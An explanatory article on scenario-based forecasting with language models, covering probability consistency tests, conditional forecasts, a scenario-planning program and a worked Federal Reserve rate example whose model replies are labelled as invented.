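In one of their experiments, students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others estimated the parts instead and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

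The higher figure was also closer to the truth, since about nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. Splitting helps when people have been neglecting an outcome that can come about in many ordinary ways, as they may with the tram's delays. But in the same experiment, splitting also raised the estimate for unnatural deaths, which was already far too high. Support theory predicts the direction of the change, but not which estimate is more accurate. It suggests splitting all the outcomes about equally finely when asking for scenarios, because five stories about delay and one about an October opening will make delay seem more likely regardless of the evidence.

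Conversely, people tend to neglect the residual outcome. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, leaving out several common ones. The participants should have moved the probability of the missing reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A list of four tram outcomes can likewise make a fifth hard to notice.

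A single story can even make an outcome seem less likely than it is. The blog Forecasting AI Futures describes people who find a flaw in one account of an AI catastrophe and reject the whole danger, and others who reject the possibility of a good outcome in the same way. The blog suggests asking what share of all possible scenarios ends well or badly, and a partition answers that question.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

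Language models give probabilities that don't add up. PaLM 2's average probabilities for a set of events and for their opposites totaled 85% instead of 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten tests for such inconsistencies and ran them on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. They asked each model related questions separately, so it couldn't see its earlier answers, and measured how far the answers broke the rules of probability.

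They measure the contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives 70% to "the line will open by the end of 2028" and 40% to "the line will open before 2029". Both sentences describe the same event. If the model had to trade at its own probabilities, a trader could buy a ticket from it for 40 cents that pays $1 if the line opens in time, then sell it an identical ticket for 70 cents. The trader would keep 30 cents whether or not the tram line opened in time.

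With fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume a market in which prices move with each trade. Moving a price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The trader does best by moving both prices to 55.5%:

- If the line opens in time: ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = −0.2321 + 0.3275 = 0.0954.
- If it doesn't: ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.3943 − 0.2989 = 0.0954.

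The model loses about 9.5 cents either way. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if a trader could use it to make a guaranteed profit of at least one cent. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% would allow a profit of one cent. These are five of the ten tests, with the share of cases that o1-mini failed. One group of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles.

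| What the probabilities should satisfy | Failed, forecasting sites | Failed, news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one event get the same figure | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| "A" and "B without A" add up to "A or B" | 60% | 63% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

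Some of these failures must be due to chance, because a model can give 48% in one conversation and 55% in the next for the same question. Averaging several answers to each question would show how much inconsistency remains.

The fourth test is the closest to support theory because it compares an outcome with the sum of its parts. If models behaved like Tversky and Koehler's students, the parts would usually add up to more than the whole. The published failure rate doesn't show whether they do, because the trader's profit measures only the size of a mismatch, not its direction. Someone could find out by checking the direction of each mismatch in the stored answers.

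Models that failed the last test more often tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from the news. For the test using an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models with fewer contradictions had slightly worse scores. Some of the link probably reflects general ability, because a model's errors on a broad knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, though less strongly (0.55 and 0.38).

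Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. It became more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably on other rules. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the tests without knowing anything about the events. The tests are still useful because researchers can run them before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028, around the time the tram line should open.

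All these models date from 2024. Telling the Future reports one forecaster's impression that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes apply probability wrongly. Asking for all the outcomes in one reply at least lets a model check the total, which separate calls don't.

### Forecasts that start with "if"

A scenario tree divides the future at each uncertain event and needs a probability for every branch. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the trams arrive on schedule. If they do, the line has a 60% chance of opening on time. If they don't, the chance is 10%. Weighting the two branches by their probabilities, as in the example of the contractor's bankruptcy, again gives 40% overall.

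The tree is more useful to the shopkeeper than the 40% alone, because she can watch for the trams and revise her plans depending on whether they arrive. But it helps only if the model takes the condition into account. A model that ignored the condition and gave 40% on both branches would produce a worthless tree, even though it would also reach 40% overall and pass every consistency test.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question means. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement but still place AI below the best superforecasters on such questions. This second-hand account gives no scores. The researchers planned a benchmark to measure the gap within a few months,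 but it doesn't seem to have come out by October 2026.

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) tested whether language models accept statements such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", where the second part is probable but unrelated to the first. The models' judgements depended both on how probable the second part was given the first and on whether the two were related, and the balance varied between models and prompts. The study didn't ask for forecasts, but it suggests one way conditional forecasts could go wrong. A model that confuses relevance with probability could lower a forecast just because the condition is irrelevant, when it should leave the forecast unchanged.

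FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial system that forecasts both branches together. This should produce fewer contradictions than forecasting them in separate runs, but the company's description includes no evidence that it makes either branch more accurate.

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Suppose the line is less likely to open on time if the city hires a second contractor. That may be only because the city would hire one after the first had fallen behind, in which case the second contractor speeds up the work. Astral Codex Ten describes how the institute plans to separate conditional questions from causal ones using Freeciv, the strategy game from its earlier forecasting tests. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see what difference it makes.

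### Six countries and five events

Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, produces scenarios without a language model. An analyst writes down the possible events, what each requires and what each changes. The program then searches for sequences of events and keeps one for each distinct outcome.

Their small version of Shell's problem shows how the search works. It starts with a united oil cartel and a region at peace. A war can break out, after which an oil-importing country can resupply its ally, and the cartel can then impose an embargo. The cartel can also split, after which the importer's economy can grow. With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens. The program rejects ten because they contain a war or a split that nobody reacts to. It rejects two more because they leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged, so they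 don't bear on Shell's decision. The two that remain are a war followed by resupply and an embargo, and a split followed by growth.

For a larger test, the researchers modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021, with 65 types of event. A script set the starting relations between countries, partly from the tone of the previous week's news. The six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. The program reached eight of them using at most five events.

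| Pairs at war at the end | Which of these wars happened by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Ukraine | none |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | both |
| Russia–US | none |
| Iran–US and Russia–US | Iran–US |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |

Five pairs go to war somewhere in the list, including all three that actually fought. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three only 2.2% of the time, but random picking is a very weak baseline. Seven pairs, including the same three, were already reported as hostile or tense at the start, and the search narrowed those seven to five.

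The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the events after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a test. Their definition of war is broad enough to include a two-day exchange of strikes. All three wars were under way at once in June 2025, but no listed outcome includes all three. Allowing seven events gave 11 outcomes, none with more than two wars.

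Some of the stories are also odd. In one, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia before Russia invades, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. The program keeps the first sequence it finds for each outcome, so a correct outcome is little evidence that the events leading to it are correct.

A second model covered a European manufacturer whose parts arrive through the Suez Canal. Its scenarios included ships diverting around Africa, as container lines did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. They did not include a production stoppage, the outcome the manufacturer would most have wanted to know about. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. That is at least six events,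 and the search was limited to five. The researchers suggest that a higher limit could reach a stoppage, but raising it to seven added no outcomes. The five-event search took 0.07 seconds, so they could easily have tried higher limits.

The program also can't return an event that nobody put in the model. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The model had no railway, so its ships went around South America.

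### What the list leaves out

Polyscene gives no probabilities, and counting its scenarios doesn't provide them. An Iran–Ukraine war appears in two of the eight outcomes and a Russia–Ukraine war in one, so anyone who treated the eight as equally likely in January 2021 would have concluded that Ukraine was twice as likely to fight Iran as to fight Russia. The count reflects how many combinations fit within five events.

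The list also isn't a partition. The program deliberately excludes the outcome the organisation already expects, which here is no war at all. That suits an exercise meant to challenge managers, but a forecaster would have to restore the expected outcome, add a residual outcome covering every combination the search didn't reach, and divide 100% probability among all the outcomes.

An older system from IBM, the Scenario Planning Advisor, does use likelihoods. It turns experts' estimates into a score for each event, with lower totals for more likely sequences, and groups similar sequences into scenarios. If each score were the negative logarithm of the event's probability, adding the scores along a sequence would be equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. But an outcome's probability would still be the sum of the probabilities of every sequence that leads to it, which a program can't calculate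 if it keeps only one sequence per outcome.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write a scenario in seconds without being given a list of events. Companies already sell something similar. Mantic, for example, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

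Abdelwahed and colleagues object that such scenarios read smoothly but often contradict themselves, a claim they cite from earlier work and don't test. They mean contradictions within a story, such as an embargo that continues after the cartel enforcing it has split. Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between probabilities. A model could write four flawless stories whose probabilities total 140%, or it could list outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping and then write a muddled story for each, so anyone using such scenarios has to check both the stories and the probabilities.

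The planner produces more varied outcomes within its model because it never returns the same one twice. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for one story at a time. Asking for a list helps, though the later entries have less substance. But a language model was trained on text about railways, and might have suggested sending Panama's cargo by train without anyone first adding that option, as the planner's model requires.

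The two methods could work together. A language model could suggest events that the analyst forgot, the planner could find the outcomes they lead to and reject contradictory sequences, and a forecaster could then assign the probabilities. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods, or this combination of them, on the same questions. A fair comparison would have to start both methods from a date after the model's training ended and specify in advance which outcomes count as different. A rerun from January 2021 wouldn't be fair, because current language models were trained on text about the Red Sea attacks and the wars.

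## One question worked from start to finish

A builder is about to take out a loan whose interest rate follows the policy rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In November 2026 she asks a language model where the policy rate will be in a year. The Fed left its target range at 3.75% to 4.00% on 28 October, although two committee members voted for an increase, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). Markets expected an increase in December and more by mid-2027, as Asianet Newsable's *Kevin Warsh To Dedicate One Of Eight Fed Meetings From Next Year* (2026) reports. A model that writes only one story will probably describe a year of rising rates, as the markets expect.

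She can take nine steps to learn about the other outcomes. Some have been tested on language models and others come from human forecasting, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the date and the source that will settle the question | Borrowed from human forecasting |
| 2. Write three outcomes and a residual outcome | Borrowed from human forecasting |
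| 3. Ask for base rates before any story | Tested on models, with gains too small to tell from chance |
| 4. Ask for the whole distribution in one reply | Tested on models for known distributions, untested for forecasts |
| 5. Repeat in fresh conversations with the outcomes reordered | Repeating tested on models; reordering untested for stated probabilities |
| 6. Average the replies | Tested on models, mostly on yes/no questions |
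| 7. Only then ask for a course of events leading to each outcome | Borrowed from human forecasting |
| 8. Check sums and chains | Tested on models for finding errors, with no reliable gain in accuracy |
| 9. Recalibrate if there is a track record | Tested on models |

The interest rate, the news and the results of named studies are real. **Every count and probability in the model's replies is invented.**

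### The date, the source and the outcomes

"Where will rates be in a year?" could refer to several rates and several days. A question that someone can settle reads:

> What will the upper limit of the Federal Reserve's target range be at the end of 30 November 2027, according to its most recent official statement that gives the range?

The answer will come from the same kind of statement that the Federal Reserve (2026) used to announce its September increase. The question names a day instead of a meeting because the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, plans to devote one of the eight meetings in 2027 to strategy and not decide on rates there. A question about the rate set at that meeting would have no answer.

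The upper limit is now 4.00%, and four outcomes cover everything that could happen to it:

- **Moderately higher:** above 4.00%, up to and including 4.75%.
- **Unchanged:** exactly 4.00%.
- **Moderately lower:** from 3.25% up to but not including 4.00%.
- **Anything else:** above 4.75%, below 3.25%, or no upper limit in force.

Professional forecasters already answer questions in this form. In a July survey, the New York Fed (2026) asked them for the percent chance that the policy rate would be in each of ten ranges. The top and bottom ranges were open-ended, and the chances were to total 100%.

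The last outcome on the builder's shorter list combines a rate above 4.75%, which would hurt her most, with deep cuts, which would help her. If the chance of a rate above 4.75% could change her decision, she should list it separately before she asks for any probabilities.

### Base rates, then the whole distribution

Her first prompt asks only about the past:

> The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate in September 2026 and left it unchanged in October. List earlier months in which it had raised the rate within the previous three months but made no change at its latest meeting. For each, state how much the rate had changed twelve months later. Count how often the rate was higher by up to 0.75 points, unchanged, lower by up to 0.75 points, or none of these. Mark any date or figure you are unsure of. Do not forecast the coming year.

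The wording limits the count to cases like the present one, a limit o3 failed to apply in the egg recall example. Suppose the model finds 20 such months, and the four outcomes followed 9, 5, 4 and 2 of them. She should check the list against the Fed's published record, because a model can get dates wrong. Several of the months may also belong to the same run of increases, so the 20 could amount to only five or six separate cases.

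Her second prompt starts a new conversation. It repeats the question and the four outcomes with their definitions, adds a dated summary of the news, and continues:

> Exactly one of these outcomes will happen. Of 20 similar months in the past, 9 were followed by the first outcome, 5 by the second, 4 by the third and 2 by the fourth. Start from those frequencies and adjust them for the evidence in the news summary. Consider the evidence for and against every outcome, but do not write a scenario. Then give the probability that each outcome will happen, not the probability that you would choose it as your answer. The four probabilities must add up to 100%.

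A single prompt covers all four probabilities because models describe a distribution better than they sample from one. The prompt explicitly defines each probability as the chance that an outcome will happen, not how often an answer appears in text.

The news summary may matter more than any of this wording. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests a forecasting agent on 64 live market questions, whose answers nobody knew yet. The agent's Brier score was 0.100 with web search. Without search it was 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

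### Three conversations, three orders

She sends the second prompt in three separate conversations so that the model can't see and repeat its earlier figures. Each time, she moves the first named outcome to the end of the named ones, and moves the past counts with it, so that each of the three appears once in first, second and third place. "Anything else" stays last because it makes sense only after the others.

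The order in which options are listed affects which one a model chooses. In tests where a model picked an option by its letter, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling mostly changed the choice among the few options the model already ranked highest, and changed it more often when the model was uncertain. A rate forecast a year ahead is inherently uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces much of the order bias to the labels A, B, C and D, so the prompt uses names for the outcomes instead. It also cites a test of four commercial models in which the bias was detectable only on moderately difficult questions. These findings don't show how much order changes a percentage that a model writes out.

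Here are the invented replies, rearranged into one order.

| Reply | Moderately higher | Unchanged | Moderately lower | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Third | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the mean of the individual replies' scores, as Murphy proves. For a moderately higher rate, the three replies gave 50%, 40% and 60%. If that outcome happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.257, while the averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the three errors are the same but in a different order, so the comparison doesn't change. The best single reply can still beat the average, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all three replies share,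 such as a wrong base rate in the prompt.

The measured gain from combining replies is small. On yes/no questions from ForecastBench, the AIA agent's score improved from 0.1182 for one run to 0.1140 for the average of ten runs and 0.1138 for their median. On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement came with the first five runs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) likewise found, on 965 questions, that the median of five replies generally did better than one. This example uses three replies to keep the arithmetic short, but five would be better for regular use.

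She should average the forecasts herself. In the AIA tests, a model that chose the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, and a model that read all ten and reasoned its way to a new figure scored 0.1168, both worse than the plain average. A model that ran new searches to settle the disagreements did slightly better than the average, at 0.1125.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Many forecasters average log odds instead. They convert each probability to log odds, take the mean and convert the result back to a probability. The two methods give almost the same result for the three replies.

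| Method | Moderately higher | Unchanged | Moderately lower | Anything else | Total before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 50.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Average of log odds | 50.0% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 6.3% | 99.3% |
| The same, rescaled | 50.4% | 30.0% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 100% |

The main complaint in the post *Average probabilities, not log odds* is about shortfalls like the missing 0.7%. In its example, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is below 100% even though one of them must happen. Rescaling brings the total back to 100%, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether the experts also discuss the other two. It is 33.3% if they do and 32.5% if they don't.

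The case for log odds is based on how human crowds behave. A commenter on the post reports that log odds and medians beat averaged probabilities on single yes/no questions at Metaculus. He also simulated experts who each looked at a developing situation at a different time. Those who looked later had more information and tended to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more weight did better. But the builder's three replies come from one model with one news summary, so if one is more extreme, the most likely reason is chance.

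Extreme replies matter most for the residual outcome. Suppose the third reply had carelessly given "anything else" 0.1% instead of 5%. The average of the probabilities would fall from 6.7% to 5.0%, but the average of the log odds would fall from 6.3% to 1.8%. A failed reply, by contrast, distorts the average of the probabilities more. Murphy considers five runs in which four give about 95% and one fails. If the failed run returns 50%, it lowers the average of the probabilities by nine percentage points and the average of the log odds by only four. This advantage of log odds matters little to the builder, because she can read three replies and discard a failed one.

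*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared the methods on 15 different models, using 94 yes/no questions that closed after all the models' training had ended. The average of probabilities scored 0.313 (lower is better), the median scored 0.343, and log odds did worse than both. But the models couldn't search, and all these scores are worse than answering 50% every time. When forecasts are that overconfident, the method that stays closest to 50% will score best, whatever its other merits. For repeated replies from one model, the better reasons to average probabilities are that the total stays at 100% and that one odd reply can't move the average far.

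### The stories come last

Tetlock's experts gave higher probabilities to futures they had just imagined, so the builder asks for stories only after she has her numbers. She opens another fresh conversation, gives the question, the outcomes and the news summary, and leaves out the pooled forecast:

> For each of the four outcomes, describe the most likely route to it in exactly three steps, the last of which must be the outcome itself. Give the probability of the first step, then the probability of each later step if the earlier ones have happened. Then give the combined probability of all other routes to the same outcome.

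If the 30% for "unchanged" were in the model's context, the model could generate step probabilities that multiply to 30%. The prompt specifies the same level of detail for every outcome to avoid the bias that support theory predicts.

Here is the invented reply for "unchanged":

1. Inflation falls clearly by the spring of 2027: 60%.
2. If so, the Fed makes no increase before the summer: 70%.
3. If both happen, the upper limit is 4.00% on 30 November: 50%.

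The main route has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. The model adds 5 percentage points for all other routes, so "unchanged" comes to 26%, compared with 30% in the pooled forecast.

She first adds up the totals for all four outcomes. If they came to only 87%, dividing by 0.87 would turn the 26% into 30% and remove the gap. In this example they add up to 100%, so the gap is real.

Next she looks at what the 5% implies. The first two steps both happen with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the third step then decides the outcome. All the other routes must therefore lie in the remaining 58%, where inflation stays high or the Fed raises the rate before the summer. A total of 5% means that in those cases the upper limit ends at 4.00% only 9% of the time (0.05/0.58). To reach 30% overall, it would have to end there 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). She can ask about exactly that, again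 in a fresh conversation and without mentioning either figure:

> Suppose that by the summer of 2027 either US inflation has not clearly fallen or the Federal Reserve has raised its rate. What is the probability that the upper limit of the Fed's target range is 4.00% on 30 November 2027? Consider both a rate that never moved and an increase that the Fed later reversed.

If the reply is about 16%, the first answer did not fully account for those routes. The sum becomes 0.21 + 0.58 × 0.16 = 0.30, and she can keep the pooled forecast. If the reply is 9%, she should reconsider the three steps, starting with the least certain. Raising the last from 50% to 60% would also bring the total to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.30, but she needs evidence for that change.

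If neither check explains the difference, she can split it. "Unchanged" becomes 28%, and she multiplies the other three by 72/70 to keep the total at 100%, which gives 51.4%, 28%, 13.4% and 7.2%. The three original replies ranged from 25% to 35% for this outcome, so a gap of four points is no larger than the model's ordinary variation. A gap of twenty points would mean that the replies rested on different assumptions about the economy. Since Paleka and colleagues found that removing contradictions didn't reliably improve accuracy, the check is most useful for finding a neglected route. The rest of the example assumes that the follow-up reply was 16% and the forecast stays at 50/30/13/7.

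The last step is recalibration, which requires a record of how the same model did with the same prompts. The builder has no such record, so she leaves her figures unchanged. On the AIA agent's yes/no questions, a fixed correction that pushed the averaged forecasts away from 50% improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that fitted corrections improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions but only 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

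### Scoring the forecast against a single story

Suppose another model writes the story of steadily rising rates and, when asked for numbers, gives 90/5/3/2. To compare the two forecasts, the Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared errors over the whole list:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2. Equal probabilities for K outcomes always score 1 − 1/K, as *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) notes, so 25% for each of the four scores 0.75. If the rate ends up unchanged, the pooled forecast scores

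0.50² + (0.30 − 1)² + 0.13² + 0.07² = 0.76.

| What happens | Pooled forecast, 50/30/13/7 | Single story, 90/5/3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately higher | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Unchanged | 0.76 | 1.71 |
| Moderately lower | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Anything else | 1.22 | 1.77 |

If the pooled probabilities are right, its expected score is

0.50 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.13 × 1.10 + 0.07 × 1.22 = 0.64,

and the same weights give the single story 0.87. The story would do worse on average than someone who knew nothing and said 25% for everything. The difference of about 0.235 equals the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts, 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05². The statistician Aldous uses the yes/no version of this result to study forecasting tournaments.

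Published scores for forecasts with several outcomes aren't always on the same scale. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* treats each outcome as a separate yes/no market and averages the scores, so the 0.64 would become 0.16. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks for only the best guess and its probability, which would reduce the pooled forecast to "moderately higher, 50%". If the rate then stayed unchanged, the penalty would be 1 + 0.50² = 1.25 instead of 0.76, because the 30% given to the right answer would earn no credit.

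Models that predict the Fed well one meeting at a time are weak support for the 90%. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents played the members of the Fed's committee, and the best version correctly predicted 93.75% of decisions at meetings in 2023 and 2024. Even if that accuracy held for seven decisions in a row and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all seven right would be 0.9375⁷, or 64%. A forecast made a year ahead also lacks the economic data that the agents had before each meeting.

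### How many questions it takes

The single story scores better if the rate ends up moderately higher, with 0.01 against 0.36. If the pooled forecast's probabilities are exactly right, there is a 50% chance of that. So the builder may well find in November 2027 that the overconfident answer scored better, but this would be almost no evidence that it was the better forecast.

Suppose instead that she had ten independent questions with the same probabilities and the same two forecasts. The single-story forecaster would still be ahead after ten about one time in ten. For a statistical test at the usual 5% level, the number needed depends on the average difference in score, 0.235, and on how much the difference varies between questions, which here is a standard deviation of 0.59. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, she would need about

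(2.8 × 0.59 / 0.235)² ≈ 50 questions.

That is enough to expose someone who says 90% when the truth is 50%. Smaller errors take far longer to detect. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, and others whose forecasts contain random errors. A forecaster whose yes/no forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

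Judging calibration takes more questions still, because she has to check each level of probability separately. If n independent events each have probability p, the share that happens will usually fall within

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. For forecasts of 50%, a hundred give a margin of ten percentage points and four hundred give a margin of five. A calibration table with five levels therefore needs up to 500 forecasts for margins of ten points, and up to 2,000 for margins of five. Each question with four outcomes supplies four forecasts, but they aren't independent, since a higher probability for one means less for the others. A few hundred questions are a reasonable minimum for a rough check.

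The questions also have to be independent of one another. One jump in the oil price could push the policy rates of most central banks in the same direction, so forecasting ten banks' rates for the same day would amount to fewer than ten tests. Questions about the next meeting would build up a record sooner than questions about next year, though a model that is well calibrated a month ahead may be poorly calibrated a year ahead.
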